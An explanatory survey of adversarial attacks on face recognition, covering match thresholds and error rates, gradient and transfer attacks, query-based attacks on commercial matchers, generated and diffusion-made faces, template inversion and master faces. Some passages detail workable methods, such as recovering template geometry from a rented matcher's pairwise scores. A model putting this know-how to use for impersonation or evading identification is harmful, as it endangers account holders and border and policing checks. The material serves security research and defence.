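# Adversarial attacks on biometric and person identification systems, and how interpretability may help detect them

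## How a biometric system recognises a person, and why accuracy is not security

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, such as their face, voice, fingerprints, iris, or way of walking or typing. Phones use it to unlock, banks to approve payments, border posts to check travellers against their passports, and police forces to look for suspects. Most current systems use a neural network to turn an image or recording into a list of numbers, then compare lists to decide who someone is. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the system miss a person or mistake them for someone else. Interpretability research studies how the inside of a neural network produces its output, and some researchers hope it can expose attacks that would not be visible from the output alone.

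Most of the research concerns faces. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic face recognition system in 1973 (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025, *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*). For the next four decades, engineers mostly designed the features that a system measured by hand. In the 2010s, these were replaced by neural networks that learn their own features from millions of photographs. The networks were accurate enough for wide use, but they also introduced the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

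### From camera to decision

When a traveller steps up to an automatic border gate, a camera takes a picture and a detector draws a box around the face. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and shifts, turns and scales the face so that these landmarks fall in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential early network, from 98.87% to 99.63%. After alignment, a network converts the face into a template, the list of numbers that represents it from then on.

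The system compares the template with a record made at enrolment, when it first registers a person. To enrol someone, it checks the quality of their photograph, computes a template and stores it. Some operators also keep the photograph so that a human can settle disputes. At a passport gate, the photograph in the passport serves as the enrolled record.

Most recent systems scale every template to length one, so each template is a point on the surface of a sphere in several hundred dimensions. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system compares two templates, x and y. The system multiplies them number by number and adds up the products: x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ and so on. For vectors of length one, this sum equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is called cosine similarity. Identical templates score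 1, templates at right angles score 0, and opposite ones score −1. In two dimensions, for example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) score 0. Training moves the templates of one person's photographs closer together on the sphere and those of different people further apart.

In the last step, the system declares a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. This threshold defines a small cap on the sphere around each enrolled template, and any image the network maps into that cap counts as that person. The system does not check how the image came to land there. This is also hard to find out afterwards, because the network blends scars, expression, age and every other visible cue into one template, and Kim and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which of them led to a match.

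### Two errors and one threshold

A biometric system can make two kinds of error: accepting a stranger or rejecting the right person. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that it rejects. Both rates depend on the threshold. In an invented example, four same-person comparisons score 0.44, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.71, and four comparisons between strangers score 0.02, 0.11, 0.25 and 0.47. With the threshold at 0.40, the system accepts all four same-person comparisons and one stranger, so the FNMR is zero and the FMR is 25%. At 0.50, it rejects all the strangers but also one genuine user, so the FMR is zero and the FNMR is 25%. No threshold removes both errors here, because the highest score between strangers is above the lowest same-person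 score.

The threshold is therefore a policy choice, which Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigns to the system's owner in his talk *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026). A raw score means little until someone has worked out the corresponding FMR. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent commercial algorithm scores the pair 6803.72 and another scores it 0.4118, but with either algorithm, fewer than one in two million comparisons between strangers would score as high. An algorithm from 2014 gave the same pair a score that 48% of comparisons between strangers would reach.

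*NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) reports that, with the threshold set for a false match rate of one in a million, the false non-match rate fell from 28% for an older algorithm to under 0.2% for recent ones.

So far the system has checked one claimed identity, a task called verification. In identification, the system has no claim to check and searches for the face among everyone enrolled, which gives a stranger many chances to match somebody. If each comparison has a false match probability ρ and the database holds N people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N, provided the comparisons are independent. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a stranger has a nearly 10% chance of passing as someone in an office with 1,000 enrolled staff. With 10,000 enrolled people, the chance is 63%. Large searches therefore need far stricter thresholds than a phone does,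 and the best systems still miss few people at such thresholds. Kim and colleagues cite a miss rate of 0.13% in a NIST test that searched for travellers among 12.4 million enrolled people.

Modern algorithms also cope with much ordinary variation. Grother enrolled his 2004 portrait among 12 million other people and searched for it with earlier and later photographs of himself, including one in full profile. Ten algorithms ranked the right record first, with high scores, for most of the photographs. But one of his conditions for a successful face search is that nobody has manipulated the image.

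### The zero-effort impostor

Testers measure an FMR by comparing photographs of different people who were not trying to resemble each other. Standards use the term "zero-effort impostor" for a person whose own unaltered face is compared with someone else's in this way. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for logging in to online services, require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group, measured on zero-effort attempts. They also restrict the use of biometrics, and the first reason they give is that the FMR does not account for active impersonation.

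At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a single try fails with probability 0.9999. Thirty independent tries all fail with probability 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.997, so at least one succeeds about 0.3% of the time. The tries are independent only if they use thirty different faces. Someone who shows the camera his own face thirty times produces nearly the same template each time, so if the first attempt fails, the rest probably will too. Paik and colleagues tested the attack with different faces, drawing thirty at random from a public collection. Those faces matched between 0.29% and 0.33% of the people they targeted, close to the calculated 0.3%, on both an open model and Amazon's commercial service.

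Thirty tries is also realistic under NIST's rules. A system may allow five failures in a row, or ten if it also checks for spoofs, before it must delay each further try by at least 30 seconds. It must switch the biometric off after 50 failures, or 100 with spoof checks. A hundred independent tries would give an attacker about a 1% chance of at least one false match.

Paik and colleagues then replaced the thirty random faces with thirty others, each computed to lie close to the templates of many people. At the same nominal FMR of 1 in 10,000, the success rate rose to between 1.7% and 2.2% on the open model and between 0.8% and 1.0% on Amazon's. The attack used no pictures of the victims and no access to the target system beyond its match decisions, although it required ordinary paid access to the same commercial matcher. The researchers tested digital images and attacked no deployed service,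 so a real attacker would also have to get past a camera and its spoof checks. The chance of breaking into any one account is still small, but across 10,000 accounts the higher rates mean around 200 break-ins, compared with the 30 expected from the FMR.

A cruder attack is to choose a pair of people who are more likely to match, since the FMR is an average over pairs. For one algorithm at a single fixed threshold, with a nominal FMR of about 1 in 33,000, Grother shows a rate of about 1 in 24,000 between young men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 between young men born in Ghana. False matches are much more likely still between close relatives. Busch (2025), in *Challenges for Face Recognition*, gives the example of two sisters whom two leading algorithms accept as one person, with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. Apple advertises a false match probability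 of one in a million for the face unlock on its phones, but warns that the figure does not hold for twins, siblings who look alike or children under 13.

Unusual images also raise the false match rate. Grother found that comparisons with very small images, such as one of 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high scores between strangers, and that both false matches and false non-matches become more common as the head turns away from the camera. Attackers therefore have good reason to seek out unusual images. Grother advises operators to keep such images out of the network.

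An attacker can also hold up a good photograph of the victim. The matcher then compares two images of the same face and returns the high score it gives to genuine users. The better it is at recognising people in poor light or at an angle, the more reliably it will accept the photograph. Low error rates offer no protection here, because the attack does not depend on the matcher confusing two people. The system needs separate tests to detect spoofs, and NIST recommends that it let through fewer than 7% of such attacks in testing, a limit 700 times as high as the one it sets for zero-effort impostors.

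### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

An attacker may try to be taken for someone else (impersonation) by raising the similarity to that person's template, or to avoid recognition (dodging) by lowering the similarity to his own. Dodging is usually easier. If only one stranger in 10,000 falls inside the cap around a template, the dodger can move almost anywhere else on the sphere, while the impersonator has to hit one particular cap. Impersonation gets easier when any victim will do. *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems* (Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva, 2023), a review for the Alan Turing Institute, separates impersonating a chosen person from trying to get in as anyone at all. In a system that searches a large database, every additional record gives the second kind of attacker another template to match.

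An attacker's methods depend on what he knows about the system. With full knowledge of the network, the white-box case, he can calculate which changes to an image will move its template fastest in the direction he wants. If he sees only similarity scores, he can try small changes and keep those that help. If he learns only whether the system accepted or rejected him, each attempt gives him very little information, so a limit on attempts becomes a real obstacle. If he gets no answers at all, he can still build his image using his own model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target network. The last three cases are black-box attacks. Kilany and Mahfouz describe an attack that falls between the two types, in which the attacker needs full access to a model to train an image generator, but not to use the generator afterwards.

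Real deployments do not fit neatly into these categories. An ordinary user of a banking app sees only a yes or a no. But Paik and colleagues point out that many services rent their matcher from a public provider such as Amazon or Tencent, and often say so openly. Anyone can buy the same service, they note, and receive scores for pairs of their own pictures. An outsider can therefore practise on the same matcher, although this does not reveal the victim's template or the threshold. This makes a defence that depends on keeping the network secret weaker than it seems.

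The attacker must also get something into the system, and can do so in five places. The first is in front of the sensor, where presenting a false or altered biometric, such as a printed photo, a replayed video, a mask, make-up or a pair of patterned glasses, is called a presentation attack. The second is the data stream, where an injection attack bypasses the camera and supplies false images, for example through software that poses as a camera. The third is the image itself. The attacker changes its pixel values before the network receives them, often so slightly that a person sees no difference, to produce an adversarial example. Laboratory studies usually feed such images directly to the model, but an attacker outside the laboratory has to upload, inject or print them, and the changes may be lost in the process.

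Attacks at the two remaining places happen earlier. An attacker can corrupt the enrolled record, either by breaking into the database or by sending the passport office a photograph that blends two faces, so that both people later match it. An attacker can also add doctored examples to the training data, so that the network learns the wrong thing from the start. After reviewing 233 papers, Maple and colleagues concluded that some of the most severe threats require no great technical skill, and they describe the printed photograph as the simplest threat of all.

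### Where these systems work and what an error costs

Border control is now among the largest uses of biometric recognition. The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) records facial images and fingerprints of non-EU travellers and has been fully operational at the Schengen area's external borders since 10 April 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Entry/exit system* page. Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction* cites European Commission figures showing that the system had logged 66 million entries since its launch in October 2025. At a gate, a false non-match delays the traveller and requires an officer to check them manually, while a false match lets someone cross on another person's passport.

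Operators of phone unlocking and mobile payment systems also favour a low FMR, because a false match does more harm than a false rejection, after which the rightful user can try again or type a code. Remote identity checks, in which a customer photographs a driving licence and then takes a selfie, pose a further difficulty because the camera belongs to the person being checked. Little public evidence about these checks is available. The vendor ROC (2024) wrote that no one knows, from the benchmarks NIST publishes, which company is most accurate at this task.

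For a watch list, by contrast, the dangerous error is a miss. The same is true when an agency searches its files to stop one person from obtaining two passports under different names. A low FMR does not show that misses are rare in either case, and a dodging attack is designed to cause them.

Police searches combine both problems. Many forces configure the system to return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores, and leave the decision to a human. If the suspect is not in the database, every name on the list is wrong. Grother cites the arrests of two innocent men, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, after searches of this sort, and stresses how hard people find it to compare unfamiliar faces. Neither case involved an attacker, but when a suspect evades such a search, the investigator still receives a list of other people's faces.

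A victim can change a stolen password but not their face, which is also visible to everyone. Grother rates faces as easy to copy, from social media, company websites or with a camera in the street, and fingerprints and irises as difficult. Engineers have developed protected templates that an operator can cancel and reissue, but NIST describes their availability as limited, and cancelling a template doesn't stop an attacker from using a photograph they already have. NIST's guidelines therefore accept a biometric only alongside a physical device that the user holds, and they require every service to offer an alternative that doesn't use biometrics.

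## Small changes to a face image that change the match

A face recognition network receives a photograph as a list of numbers. Many of these networks take images of 112 by 112 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 37,632 numbers. An attacker who changes many of these numbers slightly can change the template a lot while the picture looks the same to a person. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, have the same weakness. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) traces its discovery to a 2013 paper on classifiers by Szegedy and colleagues.

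### The attack as an optimisation problem

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a set of robustness tests for face networks, state the attacker's problem in terms of templates. Let x be the attacker's photograph, x′ the altered version, r the photograph to compare it with, and f the network that turns an image into a template of length one. The similarity is then s(x′) = f(x′) · f(r), the cosine similarity introduced earlier. The two goals are:

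Dodging: minimise s(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where r shows the attacker.

Impersonation: maximise s(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where r shows the victim.

Yang and colleagues write this using the squared distance between templates instead of the similarity s. For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2s, so the two versions have the same solutions. The attack succeeds once the similarity crosses the system's threshold.

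The number ε limits how much the attacker can change the image, and the change is commonly measured in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a bound on it lets the attacker change every value a little. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a bound on it also permits a few large changes if the rest are small. Both norms only roughly reflect what a person would notice.

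Attacks on image classifiers usually target the probability of a category. Kilany and Mahfouz point out that this does not suit face verification, which has no fixed list of identities. Attacking templates avoids this problem, because the attacker needs only a picture of the person he wants to match or avoid matching.

An altered image may achieve only one of the two goals, impersonation or dodging. For example, its template may move close to the victim's but stay close enough to the attacker's that the image matches both people. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) therefore measures the two effects separately, and presents a method that makes impersonation images better at dodging without weakening the impersonation.

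### Three ways to solve it with full access

With full access to the network, the attacker can compute the gradient of the similarity, written ∇s(x). This is a list of 37,632 slopes, one for each input value, and each slope tells him how fast the similarity rises as that value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses only the sign of each slope. For impersonation, it computes

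x′ = x + ε · sign(∇s(x)).

The attack raises each pixel value with a positive slope by ε and lowers each one with a negative slope by ε. Dodging moves each value in the opposite direction.

A toy example shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose the similarity were a weighted sum of the 37,632 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and the weights had an average absolute size of 0.001. The attacker changes each value by 0.01, or about two and a half levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, in whichever direction raises the similarity. The similarity then rises by 37,632 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.38. A pair of strangers with a similarity of 0.10 would reach 0.48 and pass a threshold of 0.34. That threshold is realistic, since *AdvFaceGAN* (Huang, 2025), a study of impersonation attacks, lists thresholds between 0.158 and 0.421 for eleven open networks at an FMR of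 1 in 1,000.

Random noise of the same strength would have almost no effect, because if each value went up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel out. With equal weights, the typical shift would be 0.01 × 0.001 × √37,632, or about 0.002, which is 194 times smaller than the attacker's. A network can therefore work well despite camera noise and still fail when someone adds an equally faint pattern designed to fool it.

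Unlike a weighted sum, a real network has slopes that change as the image changes, so the directions that FGSM computes at the start may be wrong by the end of a large step. The toy model also predicts a similarity of 1.23 after a change of 0.03 per value, although a cosine cannot exceed 1. It omits alignment, resizing and image compression, which can weaken the pattern before it reaches the network, and it assumes that the attacker knows the weights.

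Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the changing slopes by taking many small steps and computing the gradient again after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇s(xₜ))).

Here α is the step size, and "clip" keeps every value within ε of the original. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker may try several starting points in case one fails. Yang and colleagues used a version without the random start, called the basic iterative method, because the two perform about equally well.

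The method of Carlini and Wagner reverses the question and looks for the smallest change that succeeds. For impersonation, one can write it as

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(0, τ + κ − s(x′)),

where τ is the threshold, κ is a safety margin and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is a penalty that disappears once the similarity exceeds the threshold by the margin. After that, only the size of the change counts. In the toy example with equal weights and no margin, the best solution would change each value by 0.0064 instead of 0.01.

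Huang tested all three methods on three networks, with full access to each. The iterated method was a version with momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step. FGSM achieved impersonation in 85% to nearly 100% of attempts, depending on the network, and the other two methods succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner's method also made much smaller changes. On one network, it changed the image by about 1.2 brightness levels per value, compared with 6 for the other two.

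### Transfer from the attacker's own networks

An attacker who can't see inside the target can run the same methods on a substitute network of his own and submit the resulting image to the target. Success depends on the method and on how far the two networks respond to the same patterns. Huang tested the images on three networks that had played no part in making them. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's method fell from 100% to between 7% and 9%, even though Huang had set it to exceed the substitute's threshold by half. FGSM succeeded 41% to 65% of the time, and the momentum method 80% to 98%. Carlini and Wagner's method, which makes the smallest changes, transferred worst, probably because such a small change depends on the exact slopes of one network.

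How well an attack transfers also depends on how coarse its pattern is. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) compares ordinary momentum attacks with a version that concentrates on coarse and medium-sized patterns and avoids fine grain. This version raised transfer to one network from 17% to 79%. The 17% is far below the rates that Huang reports for the momentum method, so these percentages depend heavily on the budget, the substitute and the target. They can be used to rank methods within one experiment, but not across papers.

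Attackers can improve transfer by designing an image to fool several substitutes at once, since a pattern that works on all of them is less likely to exploit a quirk of one. In Huang's tests against a fixed target, 69% of the images passed as the victim with one substitute, and 91% did with four that differed in the loss function (the formula that scores a network's errors during training). Eight substitutes with more varied designs gave 89%, or 92% after longer training. Huang attributes most of the gain to the variety of loss functions, but the experiment does not separate that from the effect of using four substitutes instead of one.

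In 2021, Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *FaceSec*, asked what an attacker would gain from knowing part of the target, a situation that Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, call a grey-box attack. They tested five systems, based on VGGFace, FaceNet and three sizes of ArcFace, and varied the attacks along four dimensions:

- the kind of change, either faint noise over the whole image or a strong pattern on glasses, stickers or a face mask
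- the attacker's knowledge of the training data and of the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the network's layers
- the goal, dodging or impersonation
- whether the attacker made a new pattern for each photograph or one pattern for many

An attacker who knew the architecture trained a substitute of the same design on other photographs. One who knew only the training data used it to train several networks of other designs. Knowing the architecture helped more in most of the dodging tests. Digital stickers, for example, fooled FaceNet in 92% of cases when the attacker knew the architecture and 1% when the attacker knew the training data. The advantage was less consistent for faint noise made with PGD. Knowing the architecture gave a success rate of 93% on VGGFace and 100% on FaceNet, compared with 51% and 83% for knowing the training data. On the middle-sized ArcFace, however, knowing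 the training data was more useful, with 90% success compared with 81%. The tests used one photograph of each of 100 people, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference.

Those systems chose among 100 people who were in their training data. Most deployed systems instead compare templates of people who were not in the training data. Tong and colleagues concluded that these systems are more vulnerable, and their figures for attackers with no knowledge of the system support this for stickers, glasses and masks. PGD, however, was less successful against them, falling from 40% to 26% on VGGFace and from 83% to 55% on FaceNet. Attacks were also much less effective when many photographs shared one pattern. With full knowledge of the system, PGD fooled FaceNet every time when each photograph had its own pattern, but only 21% of the time when twenty photographs shared one.

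Yang and colleagues also found that, among fifteen networks, the attacked network's architecture affected its resistance more than its loss function did. Larger networks usually resisted better, but some of the most accurate networks were not much harder to fool than less accurate ones.

Attacks have transferred to commercial services even though these services keep their networks secret. *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (2018) reports attacks on three services without any practice queries. Dodging succeeded in 95% to 98% of attempts and impersonation in 69% to 85%. *Face-Off* (2020) reports successful transfer to three services and no sign, over two years, that they had added defences.

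Huang's more recent tests on the Aliyun, Tencent and Face++ services used stricter thresholds, with a nominal FMR of 1 in 10,000. Images made with the momentum method on a single substitute model passed as the victim in 37% to 67% of attempts, depending on the service. Huang's own method, AdvFaceGAN, succeeded in 77% to 90%. SiblingAttack, an iterated gradient attack from 2023 that also uses a network for facial attributes, succeeded in 82% to 92%, but its changes were more than twice as large and easy to see.

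### Learning from the target's answers

If the target returns similarity scores, an attacker who cannot compute the slopes can estimate them by changing the image slightly, submitting it and checking whether the score rises. Measuring every slope separately for a 112 by 112 color image would take 37,633 queries, one for the original and one for each color value, and the slopes would change as soon as the attacker altered the image. Practical attacks therefore change many values together, or adjust a few controls of a face generator instead of individual pixels.

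*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier score-based attacks that needed between 4,000 and 50,000 queries. A related attack in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) used about 10,000 queries to one network to produce a printable forehead patch that also fooled a second network.

An earlier study had cut the number of queries to 100, but its attack worked only at moderate thresholds. Kim, Paik and colleagues kept that budget and made the attack work at strict ones. Each score shows how close the victim's hidden template is to that of a known face, and together the scores narrow down the hidden template's position. The attack then generates a new face for that position, without keeping it close to a photograph of the attacker. Against Amazon's service, it succeeded for 92.8% of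 the people in a standard test set at a confidence threshold of 99, the setting that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. On open networks with the threshold set for an FMR of one in a million, success ranged from 33% to 89%. The earlier attack had passed that threshold in only about 0.2% of cases on one of the networks tested. A strict threshold, which keeps out nearly all zero-effort impostors, therefore gives much less protection if the system discloses its scores.

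When a system returns only accept or reject, a small change to the image usually leaves the answer the same, so the attacker can't estimate which changes help. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, start from an image that already gets the desired answer, which is a picture of the victim for impersonation or random noise for dodging. The attack then changes this image step by step towards the attacker's photograph, keeping a step only if the system still gives the desired answer. It ends close to the boundary between acceptance and rejection. In impersonation, the final image looks like the attacker, but the system matches it to the victim.

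Purely random steps rarely bring the image closer to the attacker's photograph, because in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always at nearly a right angle to the direction of that photograph. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of tries needed for one useful step can grow with the square of the number of input values. They therefore bias each step towards the attacker's photograph, search in a coarser version of the image and favour directions that have worked before.

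Every image in this search succeeds by design, so Dong and colleagues measured how visible the remaining change was. For impersonation on an ArcFace network, the change averaged about 12 brightness levels per pixel value after 1,000 queries, 3 after 5,000 and just under 1 after 100,000. The older Boundary Attack, which takes a random walk, still left a change of about 24 levels after 5,000 queries. In their examples, about 2,000 queries were enough to make the change unnoticeable to a viewer. They also tested ten pairs on a commercial service, where a change of about 13 levels remained after up to 10,000 queries. For impersonation, reducing the change is useful only if a human will also see the image, since the victim's photograph already passed the matcher at the start of the search.

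| What the attacker receives | Queries to the target | Measured result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing before the final attempt | 0 | 77–90% impersonation on three commercial services, FMR 1 in 10,000 | Huang |
| Similarity scores | 100 | 92.8% impersonation on one commercial service, confidence threshold 99 | Kim, Paik and colleagues |
| Accept or reject | 1,000 to 100,000 | Success by design; average change falls from 12 brightness levels to under 1 | Dong and colleagues |

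NIST's limit of 50 failed attempts, or 100 with spoof checks, stops attacks that search using only accept or reject answers, because they need at least ten times as many queries. It also stops the older score-based attacks. The 100-query attack would use up all the allowed attempts before its final one, and login screens do not normally show the scores it needs. The limit does not stop transfer attacks, because the attacker prepares the image on his own networks and may need only one attempt.

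A limit on login attempts also doesn't count an attacker's practice attempts on a public service that rents out the same matcher. Dong and colleagues ran their commercial test on such a service, which compares any two photographs a customer uploads. The service provider is better placed to notice these attempts. According to Kim, Paik and colleagues, attacks that choose each query based on the last answer often leave a recognisable trail. A fixed set of queries would be harder to spot because it doesn't adapt to the answers.

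### Generated faces

The methods so far mostly search for a new pattern for each image. A generative attack can instead train a network to produce the changes. In AdvFaces, a method from 2020, a generator alters the photograph, a discriminator learns to tell altered faces from real ones, and a face recognition network measures the effect on the match. The generator is trained to make changes that the discriminator misses but that still alter the match. This setup is known as a generative adversarial network (GAN). After training, the generator needs only one pass per photograph. Kilany and Mahfouz report a success rate of 97.22% for AdvFaces in dodging attacks.

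Huang's AdvFaceGAN follows the same plan but trains against eight recognition networks and adds a penalty for altering the structure of the image. It also trains the generator to keep the altered face similar to the original person. On one network outside the training group, 99.2% of the images matched the victim and 96.0% matched both the victim and the original person. If one of them enrolled such an image, both could match it, much like a morph. AdvFaceGAN's images transferred better than those from the simpler momentum and FGSM methods, but part of the gain comes from Huang using eight substitute networks for AdvFaceGAN and only one for the other methods.

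Newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) adapts one to each pair of attacker and victim, restricts the edits to the face and blends the result back into the original photograph. The process takes about 88 seconds per image on a data-centre processor. The researchers optimised against three networks and tested on a fourth, and the resulting faces passed as the victim in 85.9% of cases on average. The rate was 89% to 96% for three of the targets but 63% for FaceNet, where another diffusion method did slightly better. *DiffAttack* (2026) also reports strong transfer to the three easier targets.

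These averages come from a lenient test, in which Ahmadieh and Karimian set the threshold for an FMR of 1 in 100. Even the unaltered photographs passed as the victim 4.3% of the time on average, and 13.6% in the worst case. Three of the four networks were already in Yang and colleagues' 2020 collection. A diffusion-based make-up attack called DiffAM averaged 74% in this test, but only 0% to 14% when Huang ran it against commercial services at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. The two tests also differ in other ways, but the gap is too wide to use the 2026 averages as estimates for a bank or a border gate. Huang's commercial results and the 100-query attack on Amazon's service are better evidence about current systems.

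Diffusion attacks can also make changes that are harder to call small. Ahmadieh and Karimian found that their edits mainly affect broad features such as the jawline and the apparent depth of the face. Their image-quality figure corresponds to a change of roughly 10 brightness levels per value, compared with about 1 for Carlini and Wagner's method in Huang's test. The quality scores measure how well the edited image preserves the original and how realistic it looks, but not whom a person would recognise in it. If an edit gives the attacker the victim's features, human observers might accept the match too, and the result would be closer to a face swap than to an error that only the network makes.

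## Attacks that use the geometry of face templates

Most of the attacks described so far alter an existing photograph. An attacker can also choose a point on the sphere where templates lie and produce a new face for it. This works because real templates fill the sphere unevenly. If templates of 512 numbers covered it evenly, two strangers would reach a similarity of 0.231 about once in 17 million comparisons. On ElasticFace, one of the open networks that Paik and colleagues attacked, strangers reach it once in 10,000 comparisons. A face whose template lies in a crowded part of the sphere matches more people than an average face does. The templates of people who share a trait, such as their sex, also tend to lie close together, so an attacker can influence what the new face looks like.

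### From a template back to a face

Template inversion starts from a face template and builds a face image that a recognition network maps to a similar template. The image need not look like the original photograph, because the network discards much of the information in the photograph.

*LBFTI* (2026) presents one such method, which requires the attacker to obtain the victim's template, for example from a leaked database, an insider or an intercepted transmission. The attacker must also be able to submit pictures to the target network and receive their templates. He uses many pairs of pictures and templates to train a second network, the inverter, to predict the picture from the template. The attack works if the target network gives the rebuilt face a template similar enough to the stolen one to pass the threshold.

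Other methods search the inputs of an existing face generator until the generated face's template matches the target. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) tests both kinds of method and checks the results with a network not used in the inversion. But its threshold for ArcFace is 0.105, lower than all eleven thresholds that Huang lists for an FMR of 1 in 1,000.

Earlier inversion methods tended to blur the eyes, nose and mouth, and the faces they produced often failed to match on other networks. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reduced both problems by adding information about facial features from CLIP, a network that links pictures with text. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim and colleagues) lists seven published inversion methods, including this one, with success rates of 94% to 98% at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. An eighth method reached 73% at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. At moderate thresholds,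 a stolen template is therefore almost as useful as a stolen photograph for passing the matcher.

### Master faces

A master face is a single image that matches many different people. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf made such faces in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021), using StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. Their evolutionary search repeatedly kept the lists whose faces matched the most people and varied them. In some cases, one face matched more than 20% of the people in a test on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of about 13,000 photographs. An ordinary face would have matched about 0.1%, because the researchers set the threshold for a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000. To reach more people, they repeated the search and counted only those whom no earlier face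 had matched. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) extended the method to 3D face recognition, where one face matched more than 32% of the people in a test set.

*Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) suggested that master faces come from dense regions of template space. If so, a master face should depend heavily on the network, because each network has its own dense regions.

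Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested this by running the published master faces through six newer networks. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, compared with the 17% to 22% that Shmelkin and colleagues had reported for people not used in the search. The master faces' scores were similar to those of zero-effort impostors. The faces did no better on LFW than on other collections, even though the search had used much of LFW, so the change of network seems to explain the failure. But the researchers made no new master faces for these networks, so the test gives little evidence about attackers who can tailor faces to the network they target.

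Terhörst and colleagues also calculated what share of people a master face could match if an ideal network kept everyone's templates a minimum distance apart. At one fixed threshold, it could match 12.5% of the people who fit on a circle and 7.5% of those who fit on an ordinary sphere. The share falls further in higher dimensions because the number of people who fit grows exponentially, while the number one face can match grows only with the cube of the dimension. The researchers solved the problem for 3 to 10 dimensions and extrapolated to 512, so the estimate is only a rough guide. It also assumes perfect separation, but real networks have crowded regions.

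### Covering the sphere through a rented matcher

The thirty computed faces that Paik and colleagues used to beat the nominal FMR are also master faces, but the researchers found them by searching the sphere instead of the inputs of a face generator. An attacker with thirty tries wants thirty caps that together contain as many people's templates as possible, which is an example of the maximum coverage problem. An exact solution takes too long to find for large samples, but a greedy method comes close by repeatedly choosing the cap that covers the most people not yet covered.

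Suppose cap A contains people 1 to 5, cap B contains people 2 to 5, and cap C contains people 6 and 7. The two fullest caps, A and B, cover only five people, while the greedy method chooses A and C and covers all seven. For any list of candidate caps, the greedy method covers at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as many people as the best possible choice. Paik and colleagues got their candidates by clustering the templates of 93,431 people.

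To do this for a commercial service, the attacker needs the templates that its network produces, but the service gives him only the similarity between pairs of pictures. That is nearly enough. If the columns of a matrix A are the templates of his pictures, the table of all their pairwise similarities is

S = AᵀA.

Standard linear algebra then gives him a matrix L for which LᵀL = S. Any such L equals RA, where R is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Similarly, a table of distances between towns is enough to draw a map, but not to tell which way is north. The two-dimensional templates (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6) without changing their similarity.

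The attacker never learns R, but he doesn't need to. A rotation leaves every angle unchanged, so a cap that contains forty people on the rotated sphere contains the same forty on the real one. He still has to turn the centre of each cap into a face. He can place any new picture on the rotated sphere by comparing it with his reference pictures, then calculate its similarity to the centre. This gives him similarity scores for a person who does not exist, which he can use in a score-based attack to build that person's face. For Amazon's service, the researchers spent about $100 on comparisons, which an attacker would pay only once.

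Against ElasticFace and Amazon's service, the computed faces succeeded 2.03 to 8.17 times as often as random ones with 5 to 30 tries at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and 1.75 to 9.50 times as often at 1 in 100,000. Two other open networks gave broadly similar results, with a lowest ratio of 1.63. The ratios at the stricter setting depend on very few matches. For example, the 1.75 comes from a success rate of 0.014% among 10,572 people, or one or two people.

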